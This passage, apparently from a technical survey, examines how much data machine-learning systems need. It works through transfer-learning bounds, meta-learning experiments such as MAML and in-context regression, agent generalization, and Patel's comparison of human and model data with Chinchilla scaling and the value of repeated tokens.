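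A few labels can show which convention is in use in this case. If borderline growths are 30% of the images, a random sample of 20 has less than a 0.1% chance of containing none of them. If the two conventions differ on only 3% of images, the sample has a 54% chance of containing none of those images. A few additional examples can therefore reveal a large change in the labels but will often miss a small one.

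Ben-David and colleagues also asked how to combine a few target labels with many source labels. They analysed learners that minimize a weighted sum, α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error), with both errors measured on the available samples. At the best value of α, their bound is at least as tight as both the bound for using target data alone and the bound for weighting the two errors equally. Choosing α well requires some idea of how much the source and target differ.

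### What a target example is worth

The divergence term is a penalty that stays the same however many source images the team collects. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, showed that such penalties can greatly overstate the error. In one of their examples, adapted here to the hospitals, each image has a single score, and the correct rule calls it a tumour when the score is above 0.5. Source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target scores from 0 to 1. A divergence that compares each candidate rule with the correct one equals 0.25, which suggests that the error might never fall below 0.25. But half of the source images have scores in the target's range, so 1,000 source images locate the threshold about as well as 500 target images would.

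Their alternative compares errors directly. The excess error of a rule is how much worse it does than the best rule in the class, and their main results assume that the same rule is best in both settings. The transfer exponent ρ is the smallest number for which every rule satisfies

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error)

for some moderate constant C. With ρ = 1, halving the source error also halves this limit on the target error. With ρ = 2 and C = 1, a rule with an excess error of only 0.0001 on the source could still have one of 0.01 on the target.

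An exponent of 2 can arise when borderline cases are rare in the source. Suppose a fraction *t* of target images lies within a distance *t* of the correct threshold, but only a fraction *t*² of source images does. To locate the threshold to within about 0.01, a learner needs an image roughly that close to it. It can expect to find one among about 100 target images or 10,000 source images.

If source and target labels are equally noisy, *n* source examples help about as much as *n*^(1/ρ) target examples. The table applies this to 10,000 source examples. Its last column shows how many more source examples would help as much as one more target example.

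| Transfer exponent ρ | Value of 10,000 source examples, in target examples | Value of one more target example, in source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | about 200 |
| 4 | 10 | about 4,000 |

These figures leave out constants and the complexity of the class of rules, so they show only orders of magnitude. The fifth hospital's 20 labelled images would add almost nothing if ρ were 1, but would be worth twice as much as all 10,000 source images if ρ were 4.

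Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a better rate for every pair of settings with a given ρ and given noise levels. They also found that a learner loses at most a constant factor by ignoring the less informative dataset, but it is hard to know which one that is. Training a classifier on each dataset and comparing the two on held-out target images may be much too imprecise when the target sample is small and the source sample is large. Instead, they consider all the rules that do nearly as well as possible on the target sample and choose the one with the lowest source error. This achieves the best rate without an estimate of ρ.

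The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. Examples from a source with few borderline cases help little on a target with many, while transfer the other way may be easy. The exponent can be below 1, which means source examples are more useful than target examples. This can happen when the source concentrates on borderline cases or has cleaner labels, as in controlled laboratory data.

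Hanneke and Kpotufe apply the same analysis to labels that differ in price, such as cheap source labels and expensive specialist labels at the fifth hospital. Their procedure buys batches of both, roughly doubling the spending each round, and stops when either dataset is sufficient. Its total cost is close to the smallest possible, but it needs many unlabelled target images. They describe their procedures as theoretical and report no trials on real data.

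### When more tasks help

Broader prior data usually mean more sources, such as 400 hospitals instead of four. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) proved in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that more sources need not help, even if the same rule is best in all of them. (Invariant risk minimization, a training method tested on natural shifts, relies on a similar assumption.) If each hospital supplies 100 images and the labels are as noisy as the theorem allows, the guaranteed excess error stays on the order of 1/√100, or 0.1, with either four hospitals or 400. With so few images from each, a learner can't reliably tell which hospitals' data would help and which would mislead it.

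Better guarantees require additional information or a more favourable setting. A learner that knows how the hospitals rank in closeness to the target can combine their data almost optimally. If every image is clearly more likely to have one label than the other, simply pooling all the data is nearly optimal. The guarantee also improves if enough hospitals are close to the target, even if the learner does not know which ones.

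Different tasks can also have different best rules and still share useful features. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed this case. Each input has *d* measurements. Every task predicts a number from the same *r* features, each a weighted sum of the measurements, but the tasks combine the features with different weights. A learner first fits the features and the task weights together on T source tasks with n₁ examples each. It then keeps the features fixed and uses n₂ examples of the new task, the additional examples, to fit only the *r* new weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its squared error above the best possible is at most about

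σ² × [d · r/(n₁ · T) + r/n₂]

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Each fraction divides a number of unknowns by the number of examples available to determine them.

Suppose there are *d* = 1,000 measurements, *r* = 10 features, T = 50 source tasks with n₁ = 2,000 examples each, and n₂ = 100 examples of the new task. The features involve 10,000 unknown weights, and the source tasks supply 100,000 examples, so the first fraction is 0.1. The new task adds 10 unknowns and has 100 examples, so the second is also 0.1. The total is 0.2 times the noise variance, σ². Without the source tasks, the learner would have 100 examples for 1,000 unknowns, and infinitely many choices of weights would fit them exactly. Ordinary regression has an error of about σ² · d/n, so it would need 5,000 examples to reach 0.2σ².

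This is a data multiplier of 50, not counting the 100,000 source examples. The multiplier falls as the new task supplies more data, because new examples reduce the second fraction but not the error in the features. With 1,000 new examples, the total is 0.11, which regression would reach with about 9,000, so the multiplier is 9. The multiplier also declines in the formula that Hernandez and colleagues fitted for transfer from text to Python.

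The example overstates what the theorem guarantees. The theorem requires n₁ to be much larger than *d*, but here it is only twice as large. The omitted logarithm alone could raise the first fraction from 0.1 to about 0.8. The formula also describes the average over new tasks that use the ten features about equally. For one fixed new task, the guarantee can be up to *r* times weaker, in which case the terms in this example add up to 1.15.

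The theorem also requires the source tasks to be diverse, meaning that their weights together cover all ten features about equally. If all 50 tasks depend on the same nine features, the source data hardly constrain the tenth, and adding 5,000 more tasks of that kind doesn't help. The source's measurements must also vary wherever the target's do, and the first fraction grows in proportion to any shortfall.

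Now suppose that the new task also depends on an eleventh feature, which no source task used and is unrelated to the other ten. If it accounts for a variance of 0.5 in the correct answers, again in units of the noise, the learner's error can't fall below about 0.5, because extra examples of the new task only improve the learner's weights on the ten features it already has. To do better, the learner must return to the original 1,000 measurements, where 100 examples are too few in general. They might be enough if the missing feature is known to be a single measurement, because identifying it among the 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information.

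Earlier theory assumed only that the tasks are a random sample from one population. Du and colleagues note that, under that assumption, part of the error can depend only on the number of tasks, so more examples per task don't remove it. Their diversity condition lets the learner pool all the source examples. They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, assuming that a network of the same kind generates the correct answers and that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs. The second assumption excludes shifts such as the fifth hospital's new scanner. Experiments with artificial task families are needed to find out how many tasks provide enough diversity in practice.

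### Whether the assumptions hold

These theorems identify assumptions under which a few examples are enough, but they cannot establish that a particular hospital or language model meets them. Some assumptions are easier to check than others. Comparing unlabelled images can reveal a difference in the inputs, and examining fitted weights can show whether a known set of source tasks covers its features evenly. Neither check can detect a missing feature or a changed labelling convention.

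For large language models, even the quantities in the formulas are hard to define. Web text is not divided into T tasks, and nobody knows how many features a new task would share with it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes similar gaps between models and theorems. Analyses of very wide networks whose features barely change can explain why training reaches a solution, but they may not explain how networks learn features. General bounds on the difference between training and test error may be correct but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Bertran and colleagues obtained usable numbers for large models partly by controlling how much the agents learned from the validation data, but no one controls a model's pretraining in that way.

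Some recent theory narrows the goal instead. In *Model Successor Functions*, Chang and Bisk (2025) define generalization from easy to hard cases, such as from short sequences to longer ones or small graphs to larger ones. They arrange the cases in a series of steadily harder domains, each of which follows from the previous one by a specified operation. A test case may differ from the training data only in the way that the operation allows. Chang and Bisk point out that this excludes expecting a model trained on mazes to write poems, unless someone has first found a structure common to both. Their framework makes one kind of extrapolation precise by excluding the unforeseen tasks that broad generalization is supposed to include.

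Direct testing needs fewer assumptions. The fifth hospital could set aside 20 randomly chosen labelled images and keep them out of all training and adaptation. If the finished classifier gets every one right, the description-length formula applies with b = 0, and the classifier's error at that hospital is at most ln(1/0.05)/20, or 0.15, with 95% confidence, whatever its prior data were. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with the same confidence would take 300 images, all classified correctly.

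The same calculation would work for broad generalization if each example were a whole task. A learner that succeeded on 20 tasks drawn at random from some population would, with 95% confidence, succeed on at least 85% of that population. But nobody can draw such a sample from all the tasks a learner might meet, because nobody has a list of them. Experimenters can instead generate a family of tasks and sample from that, but the guarantee then covers only that family.

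## Experiments with artificial families of tasks

When researchers generate the tasks themselves, they know what a learner has seen. If the tasks are straight lines, for example, they can list every line in the training data, pick a test line at a known distance from all of them, and often calculate the best possible prediction from *k* examples. If a learner comes close to that limit on new lines, its score can't be the result of having seen the test during training.

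### Training a model to be easy to fine-tune

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a meta-learning method that looks for starting weights from which one or a few ordinary fine-tuning steps give good results on a new task. Training uses two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the algorithm draws a task τ, measures the loss L_τ on *k* examples, and takes a step of gradient descent from the shared starting weights θ:

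θ_τ = θ − α · ∇L_τ(θ)

Here ∇L_τ(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. In the outer loop, the algorithm measures the loss of the adapted weights θ_τ on other examples of the same task, adds up these losses over a batch of tasks, and changes the starting weights θ to reduce the sum. It then discards the adapted weights and draws new tasks. After training, only the inner loop runs.

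A model with a single weight shows how this differs from ordinary pretraining. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ², with its minimum at θ = 0, and task B has the loss 2(θ − 1)², with its minimum at θ = 1. B's loss is steeper, so a gradient step on B corrects more of the error. Pretraining minimizes the sum of the two losses, which gives θ = 0.8. MAML with α = 0.2 gives θ = 0.2, which is close to the minimum for A, the task that is slower to learn.

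| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Weight after one step on A | Weight after one step on B | Total loss after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.208 |
| MAML, 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.064 |

MAML's starting point performs worse than the other method's before adaptation but better after it, so a test at *k* = 0 would wrongly rank MAML lower.

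Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves of varying height and phase. A network pretrained on many such waves, which gave contradictory outputs for the same input, could not fit a new wave from five points. A network trained with MAML could, and even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it inferred the wave's shape in the other half. The points alone don't determine that shape. The network inferred it because it had trained only on sine waves, and it would presumably infer the wrong shape if the new curve were a straight line.

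They also tested MAML on images. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Given one example of each of 20 new characters, the network classified further drawings of them with 95.8% accuracy. On MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, it distinguished five new classes with 48.7% accuracy after seeing one example of each. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 28.9%, and guessing would score 20%.

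The Omniglot test used characters similar to those in the training data. Finn and colleagues picked 1,200 characters for training without regard to alphabet, so almost every test character would have come from an alphabet that also supplied training characters. Holding out whole alphabets would have made the test characters differ more from the training characters.

### Learning to learn without weight updates

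MAML's inner loop uses gradient descent, a learning rule that people designed. A sequence model can instead acquire a learning procedure through training and then apply it with its weights fixed. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training transformers from scratch on numbers alone.

For each training sequence, Garg and colleagues drew a random linear function, which multiplies 20 input numbers by 20 hidden weights and adds up the results. The sequence listed inputs to the function and their outputs, and the transformer learned to predict each output from the pairs before it. Training took 500,000 steps and covered 32 million functions. The researchers then stopped updating the transformer's own weights and gave it examples of new functions.

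The data contained no noise, so 20 examples are enough to determine the function. With that many, least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions, reaches an error of zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The transformer could not have achieved this by remembering its training functions, since even the best match among all 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 distinct functions did nearly as well, although the best match among those would leave an error of about 0.5.

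The same training method also worked for other families of tasks. After 100 examples of a small decision tree, a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, which are all that matter in this family, its error fell to 0.31. The transformer had the advantage of being trained on trees of exactly this depth, with every split at zero, while XGBoost had to search among many other kinds of tree. The transformer is not a better tree learner in general. In terms of the description-length bound, training had given it a language in which these particular trees have short descriptions.

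Garg and colleagues trained a model on linear functions, then changed the inputs and functions to see how far the learned procedure extends. In one test, all the example inputs shared a pattern of plus and minus signs, while the input whose output the model had to predict usually had a different one. In others, they multiplied the function's weights or all the inputs by a constant. Least squares has zero error in every row of the table.

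| Test after 40 examples | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 0.0006 |
| Different signs in the examples and the test input | 0.004 |
| Function's weights tripled | 0.028 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs divided by three | 0.30 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

The transformer had evidently learned a procedure that gives nearly the same answers as least squares over the range of inputs it was trained on, not least squares itself, which works at any scale. Larger transformers performed better under most of the shifts, sometimes by a wide margin even when their scores without a shift were almost the same.

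### How many tasks are enough

A learner trained on a limited set of tasks can approach a new task by looking for the old one that best fits the examples, or by solving the new one from scratch. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) worked out what an ideal learner of each type would predict and checked which one a transformer resembled.

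The first ideal learner assumes that the new task is one of the M pretraining tasks. It gives each task a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. Its prediction is the weighted average of the tasks' predictions. No learner can do better on the pretraining tasks. But if pretraining contained only lines with slopes 1 and 3, and the new line has slope 5, further examples only shift more of the weight to slope 3.

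The second ideal learner assumes that the function's weights could be any values from a bell-shaped distribution. Its estimate of them is the formula for ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is the best possible method for new tasks drawn from that distribution.

Raventós and colleagues used functions of eight numbers and up to 16 noisy examples. They varied the number of distinct tasks and, in the basic runs, kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner, doing very well on tasks from training and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

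They then kept M fixed and trained on more sequences per task. With up to about 16,000 tasks (2¹⁴), the extra training moved the transformer towards looking up old tasks, as one would expect from more repetition. With about 33,000 tasks (2¹⁵) or more, it moved the transformer towards ridge regression instead, even though looking up old tasks would have achieved a lower training loss. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the transformer matched ridge regression even on functions halfway between two training functions.

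This result complicates a common account of meta-learning. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal connection between training on a mixture of tasks and Bayesian inference, in which the training gives a network a prior over tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer's prior was close to the wider distribution from which the experimenters had drawn its training tasks, rather than limited to those tasks.

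Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had just remembered the old tasks imprecisely. They blurred the tasks in the lookup learner, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. To check whether the network had trained for too short a time, they ran smaller transformers for four times as many steps, and the threshold stayed where it was.

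The threshold only roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible functions closely enough for lookup grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If other families behaved the same way, a learner could acquire a general method from a tiny sample of the possible tasks, but three measurements on linear functions are weak evidence for that.

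The threshold also depends on the network. A small transformer switched to the general method at between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, although widening the standard transformer had no effect. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced performance. Greater capacity may therefore make memorizing easier, up to a point, so that a greater variety of tasks is needed to prevent it.

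The work also qualifies the earlier finding that 10,000 functions were enough. Garg and colleagues measured the error after a fixed amount of training, while Raventós and colleagues asked where further training would lead. For functions of 16 inputs, 10,000 tasks lie below the latter group's threshold. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two set-ups differ in noise and network size, but a transformer that handles new tasks well at the end of one run might handle them worse after longer training.

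All the new tasks in this experiment came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the old ones, so the threshold marks where a learner begins to generalize within that family. The scaling tests of Garg and colleagues show how quickly performance can decline outside it. Raventós and colleagues leave open how the threshold would apply to language, which does not divide readily into tasks.

### Building structure in or practising it

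These transformers learned all their assumptions about their tasks from training. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) instead built an assumption into its model of Omniglot's handwritten characters. It treated each character as a small program that assembles pen strokes from simpler parts and places them in relation to one another. The model learned from 30 alphabets which strokes and relations are common. Given one image of a character from a new alphabet, it inferred the programs most likely to have produced it and could run them to draw new versions. When finding the matching character among 20 in a new alphabet, the model had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people.

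Studies of human drawing fit this account to some extent. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, a review, describes experiments in which people saw a single example of a category and drew new members of it. The drawings varied widely but shared striking features, which suggests that people had formed some description of the whole category. The review also gives a rival explanation, that people learn new categories by making quick adjustments that build on visual features they already use to tell objects apart. However, on one benchmark with fewer than ten examples, people learned faster than the strongest image-recognition networks did with simple rules for making such adjustments.

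Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack systematic compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In response, Lake and Baroni (2023) asked in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* whether a standard kind of network could acquire this ability through practice.

Their test used a made-up language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. Suppose the examples show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one, and "dax fep" means three red circles. Someone who understands that "fep" means "three times" will answer "wif fep" with three green circles. Other words change the order of the circles or combine them in other patterns. Each training episode gave the words new meanings, so remembering earlier ones did not help. The network had to work out the meanings from the examples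 in its input and combine them, with its weights fixed within the episode.

People gave the right answer about 81% of the time, the network up to 100%, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 58%. The scores show that a neural network can combine new words systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had doubted. They are weaker evidence about which of the three learns best from few examples, because the network had been trained only on miniature languages of this type, and the people and GPT-4 had not prepared in that way.

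The network failed at kinds of generalization it had not been trained on, including instructions that called for longer outputs than those in its training episodes and sentences with new and more complex structures. A person who knows that "fep" means "three times" would have little trouble with a longer instruction that uses it. The network had evidently learned to recombine words in the ways its training episodes required, but had not learned a rule that holds at any length.

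Both approaches depend on knowledge that people supplied. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wrote their knowledge of handwriting into the model, where it is easy to inspect but does not help with photographs. Lake and Baroni used a general network and put their knowledge of grammar into the program that generated the episodes. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, both sets of developers had prepared for the type of task, though not for the particular characters or words.

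### Agents in generated worlds

In all these experiments, the learner is given its examples, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to obtain them by acting, and its first actions may reveal nothing. The AI company DeepMind built a large family of such problems in XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes each XLand task as a combination of a game, a world to play it in, and any other players. The games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and the generator can alter a world in small steps to vary its physical challenges.

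*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added production rules, which determine what happens when certain objects meet. For instance, two objects might disappear and a third take their place. A task can show the agent all, some or none of these rules. If the rule needed to make the goal object is hidden, the agent has to experiment to find it.

The agent, AdA, attempts each task in one or more trials. The world resets after each trial but the agent's memory does not, so it can use what it learned in the first trial during the second. Its weights stay fixed throughout. An agent that was simply good at XLand would score high on the first trial and stay at that level, while one that learned the hidden rules would improve over successive trials.

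DeepMind's researchers trained AdA with an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of what the agent could currently do, because many of the generator's tasks would have been trivial or impossible for it. They tested it on tasks with rules that they had kept out of training, including some tasks designed by hand, and had people play them too. They report that AdA adapted to new problems about as quickly as people did.

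That comparison covers only the trials. AdA had already practiced an enormous amount in XLand, while the human players had barely seen the game but had a lifetime of experience elsewhere. The result therefore measures sample efficiency on new tasks and doesn't show whether AdA needs less data overall. The held-out tasks also shared XLand's objects, controls and style of rule with the training tasks. A person who can work out a hidden rule in XLand can usually do the same with a new kitchen appliance, but AdA's scores don't show whether it could do anything comparable.

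### Beyond the practised family

One way to go beyond a family of tasks is to make its tasks larger. Chang and Bisk, whose theory covers progressively harder domains but excludes arbitrary jumps, compare this with how children learn to count. Children first treat one, two, three and four objects as separate cases, then infer that adding an object always increases the count by one. According to Chang and Bisk, deep-learning models have not generalized counting in this way.

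Chang and Bisk propose that researchers test learners along an entire series of difficulties instead of comparing one easy set with one hard set. The difficulty should rise by a step that settles to a constant size, so that the learner faces the same kind of change each time. The learner must then infer how to change a solution for one level into a solution for the next, an operation they call a model successor. The proposal is theoretical, but such tests would at least distinguish a learner whose accuracy declines gradually with length from one whose accuracy collapses just beyond its training data, which a single score for "long" cases cannot do.

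Another way is to rearrange the environment. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) trained world models, which predict an environment's next state from its current state and the agents' actions. The training data were recordings of several agents in small simulated rooms. In one room, the agents had to open a red door and then a blue one. Ghosh varied how often the recorded agents acted at random instead of following an expert's choices, then tested the models in altered rooms without retraining them (*k* = 0).

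More random behaviour in the recordings reduced the error when the room stayed the same but the agents began to act in unfamiliar ways, by a factor of up to about 100 in the most favourable setting. The pattern seemed to reverse in three rearranged versions of the two-door room. With almost entirely random recordings, the main model's average error in these versions was 61 times its error in the original room, and the ratios for two other models were 30 and 7. With almost entirely expert recordings, the ratios were between 1.1 and 3.6.

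The factor of 61 overstates the problem because the model's initial error was so small. In the original room, with everything visible and the standard amount of data, its error was 0.05 after training on random recordings and 1.04 after training on expert ones. Multiplying these errors by the reported factors gives errors in the rearranged rooms of about 3 after random recordings and between 1.1 and 3.7 after expert ones. These estimates are rough because the factors are averages over several conditions, but they suggest that both versions made errors of similar size in the rearranged rooms, and that most of the advantage of training on the more varied behaviour in the random recordings disappeared when the room changed.

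Ghosh blames the unfamiliar positions, because the error stayed about the same when he changed only the rule by which the room's state evolves. This comparison is not decisive, because a frozen model cannot learn a new rule. If its average error hardly changed, the new rule probably affected few of the tested situations or changed their outcomes only slightly. The test therefore doesn't show that these models can cope with new rules.

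Ghosh also gave some models a map, recovered from the recordings, of which variables influence which. This approach is similar to the invariance methods. Models trained on the same data without the map usually predicted the agents' unfamiliar behaviour just as well. The map helped mainly when the models' input covered only part of the room, as in a stretched version of the two-door room, where it nearly halved the error.

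Some researchers instead change how an agent uses its model. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that plan before each decision and attend only to the parts of a situation that matter for it. This improved their performance outside the training tasks, again at *k* = 0. But Zhao found that most planning agents treated the goals their models generated as reachable, even when they were not. Adding a learned feasibility check improved several types of agent.

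In the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' poor generalization to their training environments. They distinguish three ways of giving an agent more experience. For an agent that books flights on a website, the first is to collect more recordings of the same kinds of booking, and the second is to set new goals on the same site, such as changing a seat or claiming a refund. The third is to train it on sites where the buttons, the order of steps or the error messages work differently. They argue that only the third prepares an agent for a change in the rules, because a fixed strategy stops working and the agent has to learn how to discover the new rules.

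They define an environment by its possible states, the actions available, how actions change the state, what the agent observes, and what feedback it receives. Two environments count as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them, so changing hidden code is not enough. Developers can produce new environments with hand-written generators, which are easier to control and check, or with learned world models, which can produce a wider range. Ghosh's results suggest that a learned simulator may be least accurate in the rooms that differ most from its training data.

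New tasks and new environments are harder to distinguish than they appear in the flight example. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, XLand's production rules create new environments because they change what an action does. But one could also describe XLand as a single environment with a hidden setting that selects the rules at the start of each task. Likewise, an agent trained on a thousand generated websites has trained on one large family of websites, and a new site from the same generator belongs to that family.

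Training on more environments may still help, because a larger family leaves fewer tasks outside it, and Raventós and colleagues found that enough variety can change the method a network learns. To show that the benefit extends beyond the family, researchers would need to test agents in environments from another source. A second team could build these without seeing the generator, then use them to compare agents trained in many environments with agents trained in only a few, where both groups had the same number of tasks and the same amount of experience.

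## Training from a fixed supply of data, and the comparison with people

The transformers and agents in those experiments trained on tasks that a generator could produce in unlimited numbers. Language models train on text that people wrote, and they use far more of it than any person hears or reads. Much of the interest in data efficiency comes from this comparison with people.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words in 18 years, which Patel rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times. Flapping Airplanes also quotes this range.

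The ratio doesn't measure how much more data a model needs than a person to learn the same things, because the two end up with different abilities. A frontier model knows facts in more subjects and languages than any person does, while an adult can still do jobs that the model can't. A model that only had to hold an ordinary conversation in one language might need far fewer than 20 trillion tokens.

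Patel's comparison with driving has a similar problem. A teenager learns to drive from about 20 hours of additional examples, but also has prior data from 16 years of moving around in the world, or some 93,000 waking hours. Patel says that even with those years included, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data.

### Evolution and the senses

One objection is that people do not start from nothing, because evolution did their pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a baby can't inherit anything like a trained network. This is a good reply to the idea that babies inherit detailed knowledge, but a weaker one to the idea that they inherit a good learning rule. The description-length bound shows that a short description can be enough to make a learner need few examples, and evolution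 had a very large number of lifetimes to find one that suits the world. Patel mostly accepts this. He thinks evolution probably found good loss functions and settings for learning, and that the brain's equivalent of training still happens within one lifetime.

He adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each new skill even after pretraining, when an educated person can learn another programming language without being taught by a hundred professors. This claim is about additional examples, so it needs different evidence from the 200-million-word comparison. Patel points to the AI industry's purchases of expert training data, but developers may be buying much more than the minimum a model needs.

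Another objection is that the 200 million words leave out everything people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes people intelligent. But blind people still hear and touch things, and deaf people still see, so this shows only that people can do without one of the two senses, not that they can do without both.

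Even if the objection is right, a large gap remains, because 10 to 100 trillion tokens is 100 to 10,000 times as many as 10 to 100 billion. The figure for the senses is much less certain than the word count, since it depends on how many tokens one assigns to a second of vision.

### Would a larger model need less data?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If larger models learn more from each token, perhaps size explains the gap. The Chinchilla law, a formula that researchers fitted to many training runs in 2022, allows a calculation. As Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, restate it, a model's loss on new text is

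L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are fitted constants. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.

Suppose that developers have divided a fixed amount of compute between N and D so as to get the lowest loss. Raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves the compute almost unchanged. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this lowers the parameter term, A/N^α, by about 0.34% and raises the data term, B/D^β, by about 0.28%. At the best division, the two changes cancel, so

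α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. If N now grows without limit, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then be as large as the old sum without raising the loss, so a smaller dataset D′ is enough:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

For these values of α and β, the saving is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel gives it as roughly 10. The saving doesn't depend on the constants E, A and B, so under this law it is the same at every scale. Going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would give a saving of about 4.5 times.

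Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to data recovered from the original paper's figures and found exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With these exponents, the limit falls from 8.5 to about 7.

The choice of starting model affects the result more than the re-fit does. The calculation assumes a compute-optimal model, but developers often train small models on extra data because they are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models with 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for compute-optimal training. For a model trained on 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data for its size, the original exponents give a possible saving of a factor of about 140, because most of its removable loss comes from being too small. This is well above Patel's figure but far below 100,000.

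The extrapolation also applies a formula fitted to ordinary models to one with infinitely many parameters. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models did not follow such a formula. When they trained on 200 million tokens with standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. With better settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew. However, the part of the loss that larger models can remove fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, which is much faster than the law's 1/N^0.34.

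Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The calculation supports the narrower conclusion that making current models larger would not close a gap of this size. It doesn't rule out closing the gap with a different training method, because the constants describe only the method that produced the original runs.

### Reading the same text again

This is becoming a practical problem because compute is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web data grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. A developer with spare compute can train on the same text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which training for about four epochs worked almost as well as using new text. Further repetition gave useful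 gains until about 16 epochs, and the gains ended at 40.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs, then determined how much new text would have given the same loss in a single pass. In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new ones. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of a new token after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

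These values imply data multipliers. Training for five epochs repeats the dataset four times. If the repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, the run is equivalent to a single pass over 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 times as much text. Ten epochs at the same average value would be equivalent to 5.5 times as much.

Repetition can also make a model worse. In about a quarter of the repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had a comparison, the loss ended higher than after one pass over the same text. Larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of text was fixed, with the best number of epochs falling from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Going over one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the repetitions out, even with the same tokens and number of epochs.

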